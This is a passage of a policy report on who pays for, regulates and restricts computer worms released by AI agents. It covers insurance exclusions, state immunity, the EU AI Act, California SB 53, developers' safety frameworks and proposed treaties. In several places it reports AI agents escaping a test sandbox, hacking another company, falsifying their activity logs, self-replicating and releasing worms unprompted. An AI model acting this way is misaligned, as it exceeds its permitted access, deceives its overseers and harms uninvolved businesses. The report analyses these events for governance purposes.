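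Such punitive damages would give developers a reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for. But the 1% figure is a guess, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Here they would be 16 times the compensation, and American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. A legislature could much more easily require insurance, as the United States does for nuclear power stations.

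### Merck and the war exclusion

Most victims with cyber insurance will claim on it before they sue anyone. Policies commonly cover the cost of restoring computers and the income lost in the meantime, without requiring proof of who was at fault. If each of the 1,000 firms loses $50,000 and has a policy with a $10,000 deductible, insurers pay $40 million and the firms bear $10 million. The insurers can then usually sue in the firms' place. The claims are just as weak for them, but an insurer with 200 claims has far more reason to go to court than a firm with one.

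NotPetya showed how this protection can fail. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, more than the $870 million in Greenberg's account. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and several governments had blamed Russia for the attack. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in a decision made public in January 2022, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. It held that the exclusion applied only if military action was involved, and did not cover an attack on a company that supplied accounting software to ordinary businesses. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

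Insurers have since rewritten the exclusion. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed cyber attacks that significantly impair a country's security or its ability to function. The policies must also explain how the insurer and the customer will decide whether a state was responsible. The new wording gives insurers a better argument for refusing to pay if a worm like NotPetya paralyses a country again.

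A private company's accident should fall outside these exclusions, so the 1,000 firms would have a good claim. Delay is a bigger risk for them. For more than a week, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and an insurer that suspects a foreign state may want to wait until the attacker is identified. A worm that a military agent released unprompted is harder to classify. One set of standard clauses from the London market defines a cyber operation as a state's use of a computer "to disrupt, deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information". If the state wanted only a map of a network, a policyholder could argue that it had no such purpose.

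### Do insurers exclude AI agents?

Some insurers now exclude AI from the liability insurance they sell to companies. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that three American insurers, AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude liabilities linked to AI tools, including agents. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions apply to systems that produce code as well as text and images, so an insurer could invoke them if an agent wrote a worm.

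Not all insurers exclude AI losses, and some at Lloyd's have backed policies that specifically cover losses from AI errors. Many ordinary liability policies in the United States excluded damage to electronic data well before AI agents became a concern. The logistics company's general policy might therefore not have paid even without an AI exclusion, and the company might have needed separate cyber or professional cover.

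AI exclusions also matter to the victims. Suppose all 1,000 firms win their lawsuit, but the logistics company's insurer refuses to pay because of an exclusion and the company goes bankrupt. The firms are then unlikely to collect their $50 million judgment.

### When the worm came from a government

Suppose instead that a foreign military unit's agent released the worm while mapping a network. The state would have ample money to pay the firms, but state immunity would probably stop them from suing it. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, foreign states are immune unless an exception applies. One exception covers wrongful damage to property in the United States, but a federal appeals court in Washington read it narrowly in 2017. An American living in Maryland had sued Ethiopia for infecting a home computer with spyware. The court dismissed the case because the exception applies only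 if the whole wrong takes place in the United States, and Ethiopia had planned the operation and sent the spyware from abroad.

The firms would have a new argument that the whole wrong happened in the United States if an AI agent wrote and released the worm on its own while running on an American server. A court would probably look instead at where the military unit deployed the agent, because the state's responsibility rests on the unit's conduct.

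English courts have been somewhat more open to suits against foreign states. In 2022 the High Court allowed a Saudi dissident in London to sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on two phones. But that claim was for personal injury, and the British exception to state immunity covers only injury and damage to tangible property, so claims by firms that lost data and sales might still fail.

People can sometimes sue their own government, but the United States keeps its immunity for policy decisions and wartime combat activities. Partly because of these barriers, some scholars have proposed "war torts", which would make states compensate civilians for certain wartime harms.

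A private contractor is easier to sue. NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, argued that it shared its customers' immunity, but an American appeals court rejected this in 2021. In May 2025, a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $168 million, which a judge later cut to about $4 million. WhatsApp had sued partly under the CFAA, which it could do because NSO had broken into its systems on purpose. If a contractor's agent released a worm unprompted, the contractor would have no immunity either, but the worm's victims would have to rely on the same uncertain claims as the 1,000 firms.

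## What must AI developers do to prevent a release?

Developers of the most capable AI models must assess whether a model could help people launch cyberattacks or could escape human control, act to reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. European law is the most demanding. California's law apparently did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, and Congress has not yet passed such a law. These duties work best when a company can monitor and stop its own model, which nobody can do when a worm runs a downloaded model on hijacked computers.

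### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures could harm the EU as a whole. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties also apply to open-weight models in this group.

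These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, two of which are directly relevant to worms. "Cyber offence" covers models that make large attacks easier or more damaging. "Loss of control" covers models that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down, and the code lists self-replication among the possible causes.

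The code also sets deadlines for a first report after a serious incident.

| What the model was involved in | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

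The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The developer must also look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports and research papers.

Under the code, OpenAI would probably have had five days to report the Hugging Face intrusion once it knew its models were responsible. But the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, which could cover the internal model behind most of the hacking. The duty to report is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a commercial model.

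### Were the EU's rules built for static software?

*When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), argues that the EU wrote its rules for human operators and static software. A regulator can test static software once and expect it to keep behaving the same way. But an agent's behaviour depends on the data it reads and the tools it acquires, so an agent that passes a security assessment today may be unsafe next month. The danger also comes less from outside intruders than from trusted systems misusing access they already have. Csernatoni and Pawlak want rules on what agents may do while running, with monitoring, logs and a way to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes.

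This criticism is too strong when applied to the AI Act. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for systems that adapt after deployment, and the code requires signatories to keep monitoring their models after release. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe the Act mainly as a set of banned practices and rules for high-risk uses, and omit the duties on providers of models with systemic risk.

Their argument is stronger for the companies that use agents. The Act requires logs and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but an agent that updates warehouse terminals isn't on the list. The logistics company therefore has no duty under these rules to limit which passwords its agent can use or to record what the agent does, although those precautions would do the most to prevent its worm.

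Csernatoni and Pawlak also doubt that Europe can rely on safeguards set by American developers. In February 2026 the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance, and the defence department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A government that wants a worm can put similar pressure on a developer, and European regulators have little say because the AI Act exempts military systems.

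### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face breach

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold, and imposes its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

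Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
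- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and did not cause damage on that scale, so only deception could have made it reportable. Mission Local reports that a senior official at California's emergency services office told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the exclusion for evaluations as one reason.

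That reason is doubtful. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking on set tasks, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. In July, when they wrote, they were also unsure whether the agents had deceived anyone. Investigators have since reported that agents falsified parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to show. The remaining obstacle is the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy.

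The larger problem is that a developer may have to understand an incident fully before it knows whether to report it. Arnold and Llerena would instead require short reports on unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous capability and security failures, even if nobody is hurt. An agency could then ask for more detail where needed. This approach would work well for worms, because a small outbreak in a test network is the best warning of a large one outside. Under SB 53, even an escaped worm that cost its victims $50 million could go unreported if nobody was injured and no model deceived its developer.

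SB 53's other weakness is that each company writes the plan it must follow. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that this model could not. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. A regulator enforcing such a plan may therefore have to rely on the company's own tests and its interpretation of the plan.

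State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. It would have required outside audits and a kill switch, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. On 22 August 2026, according to Goryachev, the company asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring during training and testing and stronger security throughout development.

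### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad powers for the state's financial regulator to write and enforce further rules. But the Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California, so the shorter deadline will not help with events outside that definition. The regulator's power to write rules may be more useful.

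The three main proposals in Congress are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for some harm to third parties. None is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers. Audits would do most to prevent a worm if they covered testing as well as release. OpenAI's agents escaped before any release, and staff saw an alert but let the test continue. An independent auditor with access to that alert might have asked for a halt, if the law gave the auditor enough authority to challenge the staff's judgement.

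### What the companies' own frameworks say

Many of these laws rely on frameworks in which companies set their own capability thresholds and say what they will do when a model reaches one. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" cyber capability if it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or find and exploit important flaws automatically. It has "Critical" capability if, for example, it can develop working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help. A High model needs strong safeguards before release. OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

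OpenAI has already had to apply the Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026 it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the threshold, and on 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had. Meanwhile, it paused one kind of training on models it intended to release, for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that some Astra training and testing continued under stricter security. This was not a complete halt, though OpenAI could answer that it had by then specified the safeguards.

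The new monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An hour's delay might be tolerable for a worm that spreads as fast as WannaCry but would be far too long for one as fast as Slammer. In November OpenAI announced further measures. Training now takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

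Anthropic's 2024 policy called for further study of cyber operations but set no formal threshold for them. The company still withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework does set a threshold, which covers models that give substantial help with high-impact cyber attacks.

### Did companies drop their replication thresholds?

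Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of relaxing their rules on self-replication while their models rapidly improved at it. The basic claim is right, but the timing is mostly wrong.

| Company | Earlier treatment of self-replication | Later treatment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Part of "Model Autonomy", a category with formal thresholds | A research category since April 2025 |
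| Anthropic | A trigger for stronger safeguards in 2023 | A checkpoint that prompts more tests from October 2024, then dropped in February 2026, according to Live in the Future |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold in May 2024 for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves | No such threshold since February 2025 |

Palisade's figures compare models from May 2025 and May 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all downgraded or removed their thresholds before May 2025, and only Anthropic's final step fell within the period. Live in the Future is also wrong to suggest that OpenAI stopped treating replication as a safety concern. OpenAI said it made the change because its account of how replication would cause severe harm was not yet mature enough, and its framework allows it to restore the category.

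A separate test for replication could catch worm-capable models that OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds miss. Those thresholds concern powerful attacks, but a model that is mediocre at hacking can still run a successful worm by retrying, as Guan and colleagues' model did, and such a model might fall short of the High threshold. OpenAI can fairly argue that the change makes little difference for worms, because it would assess the ability to break into computers under cybersecurity, and its research category covers only replication that does not depend on abilities it already tracks.

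According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development at certain red lines. A replication threshold would have limited value if a company that reached it no longer had to pause.

### A worm with no provider

Even a perfect set of duties would leave a large gap. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught the hackers who misused Claude in 2025 only because the hackers were using its platform. If the extortion gang downloads an open model, the developer can't see the gang's instructions, refuse them or close its account. A worm like Guan and colleagues', which ran an open model on captured machines, has no supplier to cut it off.

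Regulators can try to move the duties to other companies. Csernatoni and Pawlak propose cutting hostile users off from cloud computing, hosting and payment services. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* would extend security duties to companies that host models, to deployers and to users. These measures would catch a gang that rents its servers, but a worm that steals computing power needs no account or payment. Such a worm does need machines that can run a capable model, and because these are few, their operators could do a great deal to stop it by securing them and watching for unexplained use.

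A developer can also act before it publishes the weights. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material on cyber attacks from the training data of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Such filtering can make a model worse at hacking but is unlikely to make it harmless, because much of the skill involved is ordinary programming, which developers want to keep. Someone with enough computing power could also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

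Removing that knowledge also hinders defenders. When commercial models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, the company used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model that it could run on its own hardware. Bailey (2026) concludes in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that defenders need more capable open models. That is a strong argument against a general ban, but it doesn't follow that every developer should publish a model before testing whether it can drive a worm.

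### Making devices harder to infect

The other way to limit a worm that has no provider is to protect its potential victims. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places duties on manufacturers of most products that connect to a network, from home routers to business software. They must sell products without known exploitable flaws, make the default settings secure, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also limit the harm their products can do to other devices and networks, which matters when a worm has taken over a product.

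Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

These rules work regardless of who wrote the worm or which model controls it, and they can stop it without protecting every machine. At its most dangerous, each copy of the fuel-depot worm infects an average of 1.1 others. If updates protect a random tenth of the vulnerable machines, that average falls to 0.99 and the worm eventually dies out. To stop a worm whose copies each infect five others, updates would have to protect more than 80% of the vulnerable machines.

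The benefits will arrive slowly, since most of the duties don't cover products sold before December 2027 unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Owners also have to install the updates, which many of WannaCry's victims had not done. Automatic updates matter even more against a worm like Guan and colleagues', because it can find flaws through the same notices that alert owners to them.

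## What new international rules have been proposed?

Researchers, campaigners and governments have proposed several international rules that could limit worms released by AI agents, but states have not yet agreed to any of them. Most of the proposals would guide or bind governments, including their armed forces, which laws on AI developers largely do not cover.

| Proposal | Gap it would fill | Who would have to follow it | Legal force |
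|---|---|---|---|
| Norm against indiscriminate operations | No specific peacetime rule against uncontrolled worms | States | Voluntary |
| Red flags for irresponsible operations | Existing norms are too vague for the people running operations | States and the hackers they back | Voluntary |
| Model clause on state responsibility | A government might blame the machine | States that accept the clause | Binding |
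| Notice to legislatures | Parliaments may not learn that a government has deployed an autonomous cyber weapon | Governments | Binding under national law |
| "War torts" | Victims go unpaid when nobody is at fault | States at war | Binding |
| Agreement on autonomous weapons | No specific rules for weapons that choose their own targets | States that join | Undecided |
| Ban on self-replicating AI | No international limit on models that copy themselves | States and, through them, developers | Binding, if states agree |
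| Manchester Compact | No shared commitment to human control of AI | Countries that join | Not yet clear |

### A peacetime norm against indiscriminate worms

International humanitarian law (IHL) bans indiscriminate attacks only in armed conflict, and the governments that condemned WannaCry named no equivalent rule for peacetime. To fill this gap, Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano (2021), in *Limiting Viral Spread*, propose a voluntary norm that states should design cyber operations so that they do not inflict damage indiscriminately. Besides applying below the threshold of force, the norm departs from IHL in three ways:

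- It counts lost data and other digital damage as well as physical harm.
- It does not sort targets into lawful and unlawful ones. An operation breaches the norm if its designers did not try to confine the payload to a particular system.
- It drops the distinction between an unlawful weapon and an unlawful use of a lawful one, because the design of an automated worm determines how it behaves. States would review the design of each operation before launch.

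A state would breach the norm even if its worm spread by accident, for example because of a coding error or an unexpected interaction between systems.

Kaminska and colleagues argue that outsiders can check compliance with the norm by taking captured malware apart. They conclude that Stuxnet complied and NotPetya did not. NotPetya's creators had collected the identification numbers of Ukrainian organisations that used the infected accounting software, which suggests they expected to reach many victims and wanted to know which ones. NotPetya did not check what kind of machine it had reached before doing damage. Stuxnet's creators first had an insider carry the worm into the Natanz plant on a USB stick. They later infected five contractors, and the worm escaped through the contractors' other customers. It reached the oil company Chevron but did no damage there because its payload stayed inactive.

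The norm seems too permissive because it allows worms aimed at a particular system, including one that shuts down only a chosen hospital. Its supporters can reply that the voluntary UN norms already discourage attacks on critical infrastructure, so this one only needs to cover uncontrolled spread.

AI agents create a more serious problem for the norm. Kaminska and colleagues did not consider autonomy in 2021 and called the debate about AI-enabled attacks "relatively overhyped". Guan and colleagues have since built a worm steered by a model. The design of such a worm does not determine what it will do, so an investigator who takes apart a captured copy cannot be sure how it would have behaved elsewhere. The norm could still work if reviewers insisted on limits that the model cannot change.

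There is some demand for a norm on autonomous cyber operations. Brazil, Ecuador and the Netherlands wanted a UN working group's 2021 report to list automated and autonomous cyber operations as a concern. The Netherlands warned that nobody controls such operations once they are launched. The group could not reach consensus on including the concern, so it appeared only in the chair's summary.

### Red flags for operators

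Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) offers more practical guidance. Interface, a European technology policy think tank, interviewed 34 specialists and drew up seven "red flags", signs that a state-backed operation outside armed conflict is irresponsible and that the victim should respond firmly:

1. Causing physical harm, injury or death
2. Inflicting widespread psychological harm
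3. Intervening in domestic political processes
4. Triggering physical disruption or destruction
5. Planting access in civilian infrastructure for later disruption
6. Preparing the military battleground
7. Lacking or losing control of the operation

The seventh flag covers worms without reliable kill switches, code that operators wrote with generative AI and did not review thoroughly, and private hackers whom a government encourages but does not supervise. A military unit that let an agent write and launch its own code would raise this flag even if the code did little damage.

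Interface also lists the destruction of Iran's centrifuges under the fourth flag, which makes Stuxnet irresponsible by its standard even though Stuxnet complies with the norm that Kaminska and colleagues propose. That norm concerns whether the attackers confined the damage to their target, while Interface considers whether a state should cause that kind of damage in peacetime at all.

The red flags could encourage governments to react too quickly. Interface thinks that a state may sometimes be entitled to disable a poorly controlled worm before it takes full effect. But a government that acts before it knows where an attack came from might target the wrong country. In the first days after the Hugging Face intrusion, a government would have had to act without that knowledge. Interface partly addresses this concern by reserving firm responses for cases where technical attribution is sufficiently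 certain and including milder ones, such as diplomatic protests, sanctions and indictments.

### A treaty clause and a score for human control

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a treaty clause to stop states from avoiding responsibility by blaming their autonomous systems. A state that authorises an autonomous cyber system would be responsible for harm the system causes within the limits of that authorisation, even if no human operator helped choose the target. To escape responsibility, the state would have to show both that the system scored above a threshold for human control when it was deployed and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits.

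The score combines five ratings, each between 0 and 1:

Score = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

| Rating | What it measures | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| U (understand) | How well the state had studied the system's behaviour before using it | 0.60 |
| P (predict) | Whether the state could list the targets in advance | 0.55 |
| O (override) | Whether someone could stop the system while it was running | 0.29 |
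| T (time) | How long people had to react before the effects became irreversible | 0.35 |
| A (audit) | Whether an outside body could check a record of its actions | 0.30 |

Stuxnet scores 0.44, NotPetya 0.23 and WannaCry 0.20. The threshold depends on the target:

Threshold = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R)

Nayak and colleagues set the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm at 15. If the most civilian-looking target has a 0.85 probability of really being civilian, the threshold is 0.875. For wholly civilian targets, it is 0.98. All eleven real operations they assessed scored below 0.875.

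These figures are less exact than they look. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and thresholds are illustrative and that no court has adopted a ratio of 15. They also gave the lowest rating wherever public records lacked information. They say this biases the scores against their own finding, but low ratings make it easier to conclude that every operation failed.

The comparison with Stuxnet also depends heavily on π. Stuxnet's payload was built for one plant. If the attackers had been 80% sure that the plant was a military target, π would be 0.2 and the threshold about 0.42, and Stuxnet would pass on its total score despite its poor rating for override. Nayak and colleagues guard against this by also requiring a minimum for each rating (about 0.93 for override), so the separate minimums are more useful than the total.

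It is unclear whether any system could reach the passing threshold of 0.875. Nayak and colleagues scored a hypothetical well-governed defensive system at 0.91, but when they asked three copies of a language model to rate it independently, the scores were between 0.80 and 0.82. The five questions are still a good checklist for a weapons reviewer, even without a score.

The proposed clause could leave victims worse off than they are under existing law. Under the articles on state responsibility, a state answers for its armed forces even when they exceed their instructions. The clause covers only harm within the limits of the authorisation. If a unit authorised an agent to map a network and the agent released a worm, the government could argue that the worm fell outside the clause. Drafters could fix this by adding that the clause does not reduce any responsibility under existing law. The clause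 would then have one advantage for victims, because its reference to "harm" might spare them from showing which international rule the worm broke.

The clause would not help a victim who does not know where a worm came from. Nayak and colleagues assume that investigators have already traced the operation to a state and leave the standard of proof to later work.

### Notifying legislatures

Malik and colleagues propose that governments give parliamentary committees a 72-hour notice confirming that officials have assessed proportionality and describing the intended targets and the foreseeable harm to others. Any country could adopt this rule alone, without a treaty.

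Most countries would have to change their law first, because the statutes that give these committees access to secrets often bar them from reviewing current operations. Australia's committee may not review particular operations at all. Britain's may do so only if the committee and the prime minister agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation, so the prime minister can block scrutiny of the government. American law comes closer to the proposal. The defence secretary must notify Congress's defence committees in writing within 48 hours of any sensitive military cyber operation, although the 48 hours start with the operation rather than its authorisation.

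Malik and colleagues model their proposal on Canada's rules. A Canadian minister can block a review of an ongoing operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. Under the proposal, the committee would receive notice when an operation starts, and a minister could delay only the review that follows.

A government might avoid the duty by never completing the internal finding that triggers it. Malik and colleagues call this a real vulnerability and would tie the duty to the authorisation instead. That would cover an attack that officials authorise, but not a worm that an agent releases unprompted when authorised for some other task. The proposal also depends on an independent legislature, and Malik and colleagues found no institution in China with a comparable mandate.

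### War torts

*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) proposes that states should pay compensation when an autonomous weapon they field commits a serious violation of IHL, even if nobody acted intentionally or carelessly. The violation would be a tort, which is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. It might not be a war crime, because a war crime requires a guilty person and an autonomous weapon can do terrible harm without one.

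Crootof gives two main reasons for strict liability. First, victims could almost never prove which designer, programmer or commander had been careless. Second, under a negligence rule, a state that takes reasonable care owes no compensation, however often it uses a dangerous weapon. Strict liability gives the state a reason to use the weapon less as well as to take care.

The 2016 proposal would cover fewer worms than its name suggests, because it still requires a violation of IHL, and proportionality depends on what a commander could reasonably expect. If the planners of the fuel-depot attack reasonably expected their worm to disable 400 civilian machines and it disabled 141,000, they may not have violated IHL, in which case the victims would get nothing under the proposal. Crootof also suggests that negligence may be a better standard for non-lethal weapons, which would include most worms.

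*War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) proposes making states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts of war as well as unlawful ones, which would cover the fuel-depot victims. Neither this proposal nor the narrower one would help the 1,000 firms hit by the logistics company's worm, because its release was unrelated to an armed conflict.

Victims would also need somewhere to sue. The International Court of Justice can act only if both states consent, so Crootof suggests a specialised tribunal where independent representatives could bring cases for victims who can't afford to sue or whose governments don't want to offend the other state. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) argues that one-off bodies, such as the claims commission proposed for Ukraine, help specific, politically popular groups but have limited reach.

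Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate*, warns that a rule close to strict liability would probably upset the balance of power and interests in the laws of armed conflict. For example, a party could move its military servers into civilian data centres to increase the compensation its enemy would owe for attacking them. But civilians bear most of the losses under the present balance. Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, point out that states owe nothing for lawful harm, and that victims of unlawful harm often receive nothing either. A war torts treaty could address the data centre problem by reducing what the attacker owes when the other side has deliberately put civilians at risk.

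It is less clear why states would agree to pay. Negotiators have produced more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have come into force. Crootof replies that governments object more to blame than to payment. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and the United States later paid $61.8 million to settle the case without admitting fault. Crootof also expects that if states create no civil remedy, public anger after a disaster will lead courts to stretch criminal law. That pressure would be much weaker after a worm that cost companies money than after a massacre.

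### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons in armed conflict. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has been drafting possible rules. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

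This wording does not settle whether code alone can qualify. The campaign group Article 36 (2025) warned that an earlier phrase, "an integrated combination", could imply that every part must be in one physical unit. Adding "functionally" makes it easier to include a worm that runs on thousands of machines and takes its instructions from a model on one of them. But the system must still include a weapon, and states disagree about whether code is one. The word "lethal" may also exclude a worm that shuts down fuel pumps, though one that disables a hospital's life-support equipment would be more likely to qualify.

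The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report left out some of the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The decision fell to a review conference in Geneva that November, where every state had a veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft grew weaker. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the final morning, the draft referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned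 prohibitions.

The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument, and states will then decide whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss government called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

Campaigners count 98 states that support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons or are open to negotiating one, and these states could draft it in another forum. Governments did this for land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might also fail to bind the states most able to build them. To cover worms, the treaty would need to mention code explicitly.

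### Replication bans and the Manchester Compact

In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing declared that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched during the UN General Assembly, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026 and gave self-replication as one example. That deadline is close, and governments have not reached such an agreement.

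A ban on AI that copies itself would cover a worm that carries its own model from machine to machine, but not the logistics company's agent, which copied a short script and left the model where it was. To cover both, the ban would need to apply to agents that release any self-propagating code without permission.

A ban on the ability to replicate would also come too late. Palisade's tests showed that a small, freely available model already has this ability, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Governments could instead ban running a system that replicates without approval, and require developers to test for the ability before they publish a model. Running such a system is easier to define than the ability to replicate, but inspectors would still struggle to detect it on privately owned machines.

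Britain's proposal is broader. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency, which would cover human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI.

The part on disclosure could be much more useful than a general promise to keep humans in control, because a government cannot warn other countries about an escaped agent if the developer never reports it. The general promise would give a government no guidance when an agent's worm is spreading through foreign hospitals. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so a shared duty to report incidents would cover the countries that matter most. Those countries would have to agree to it, though,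 and the autonomous weapons talks have shown that their agreement is hard to get.

### The case for no new rules

Opponents of new rules argue first that the existing ones are adequate. JURIST reports that at the November conference, Russia said international humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies, while the United States preferred voluntary norms to an immediate treaty. The argument is partly persuasive for worms, because the ban on indiscriminate attacks applies to any weapon, and a state is responsible for its army's worm whether a soldier or an AI agent released it. General rules like these also last longer than definitions tied to one technology.

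A second argument is that new text could weaken the law. Negotiators who need every state's consent may settle for less than the law already requires, and a government could then argue that whatever they left out is permitted. This can happen even when the drafters want stricter rules, as with the clause that Nayak and colleagues proposed. Løvold reports that one draft in Geneva would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Governments could end up quoting such a text even if it summarized the law poorly.

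New rules may also go unenforced. Russia denied releasing NotPetya, and North Korea denied releasing WannaCry. Another set of rules is unlikely to deter a government willing to release an uncontrolled worm in secret, while more careful governments would accept the restrictions and paperwork.

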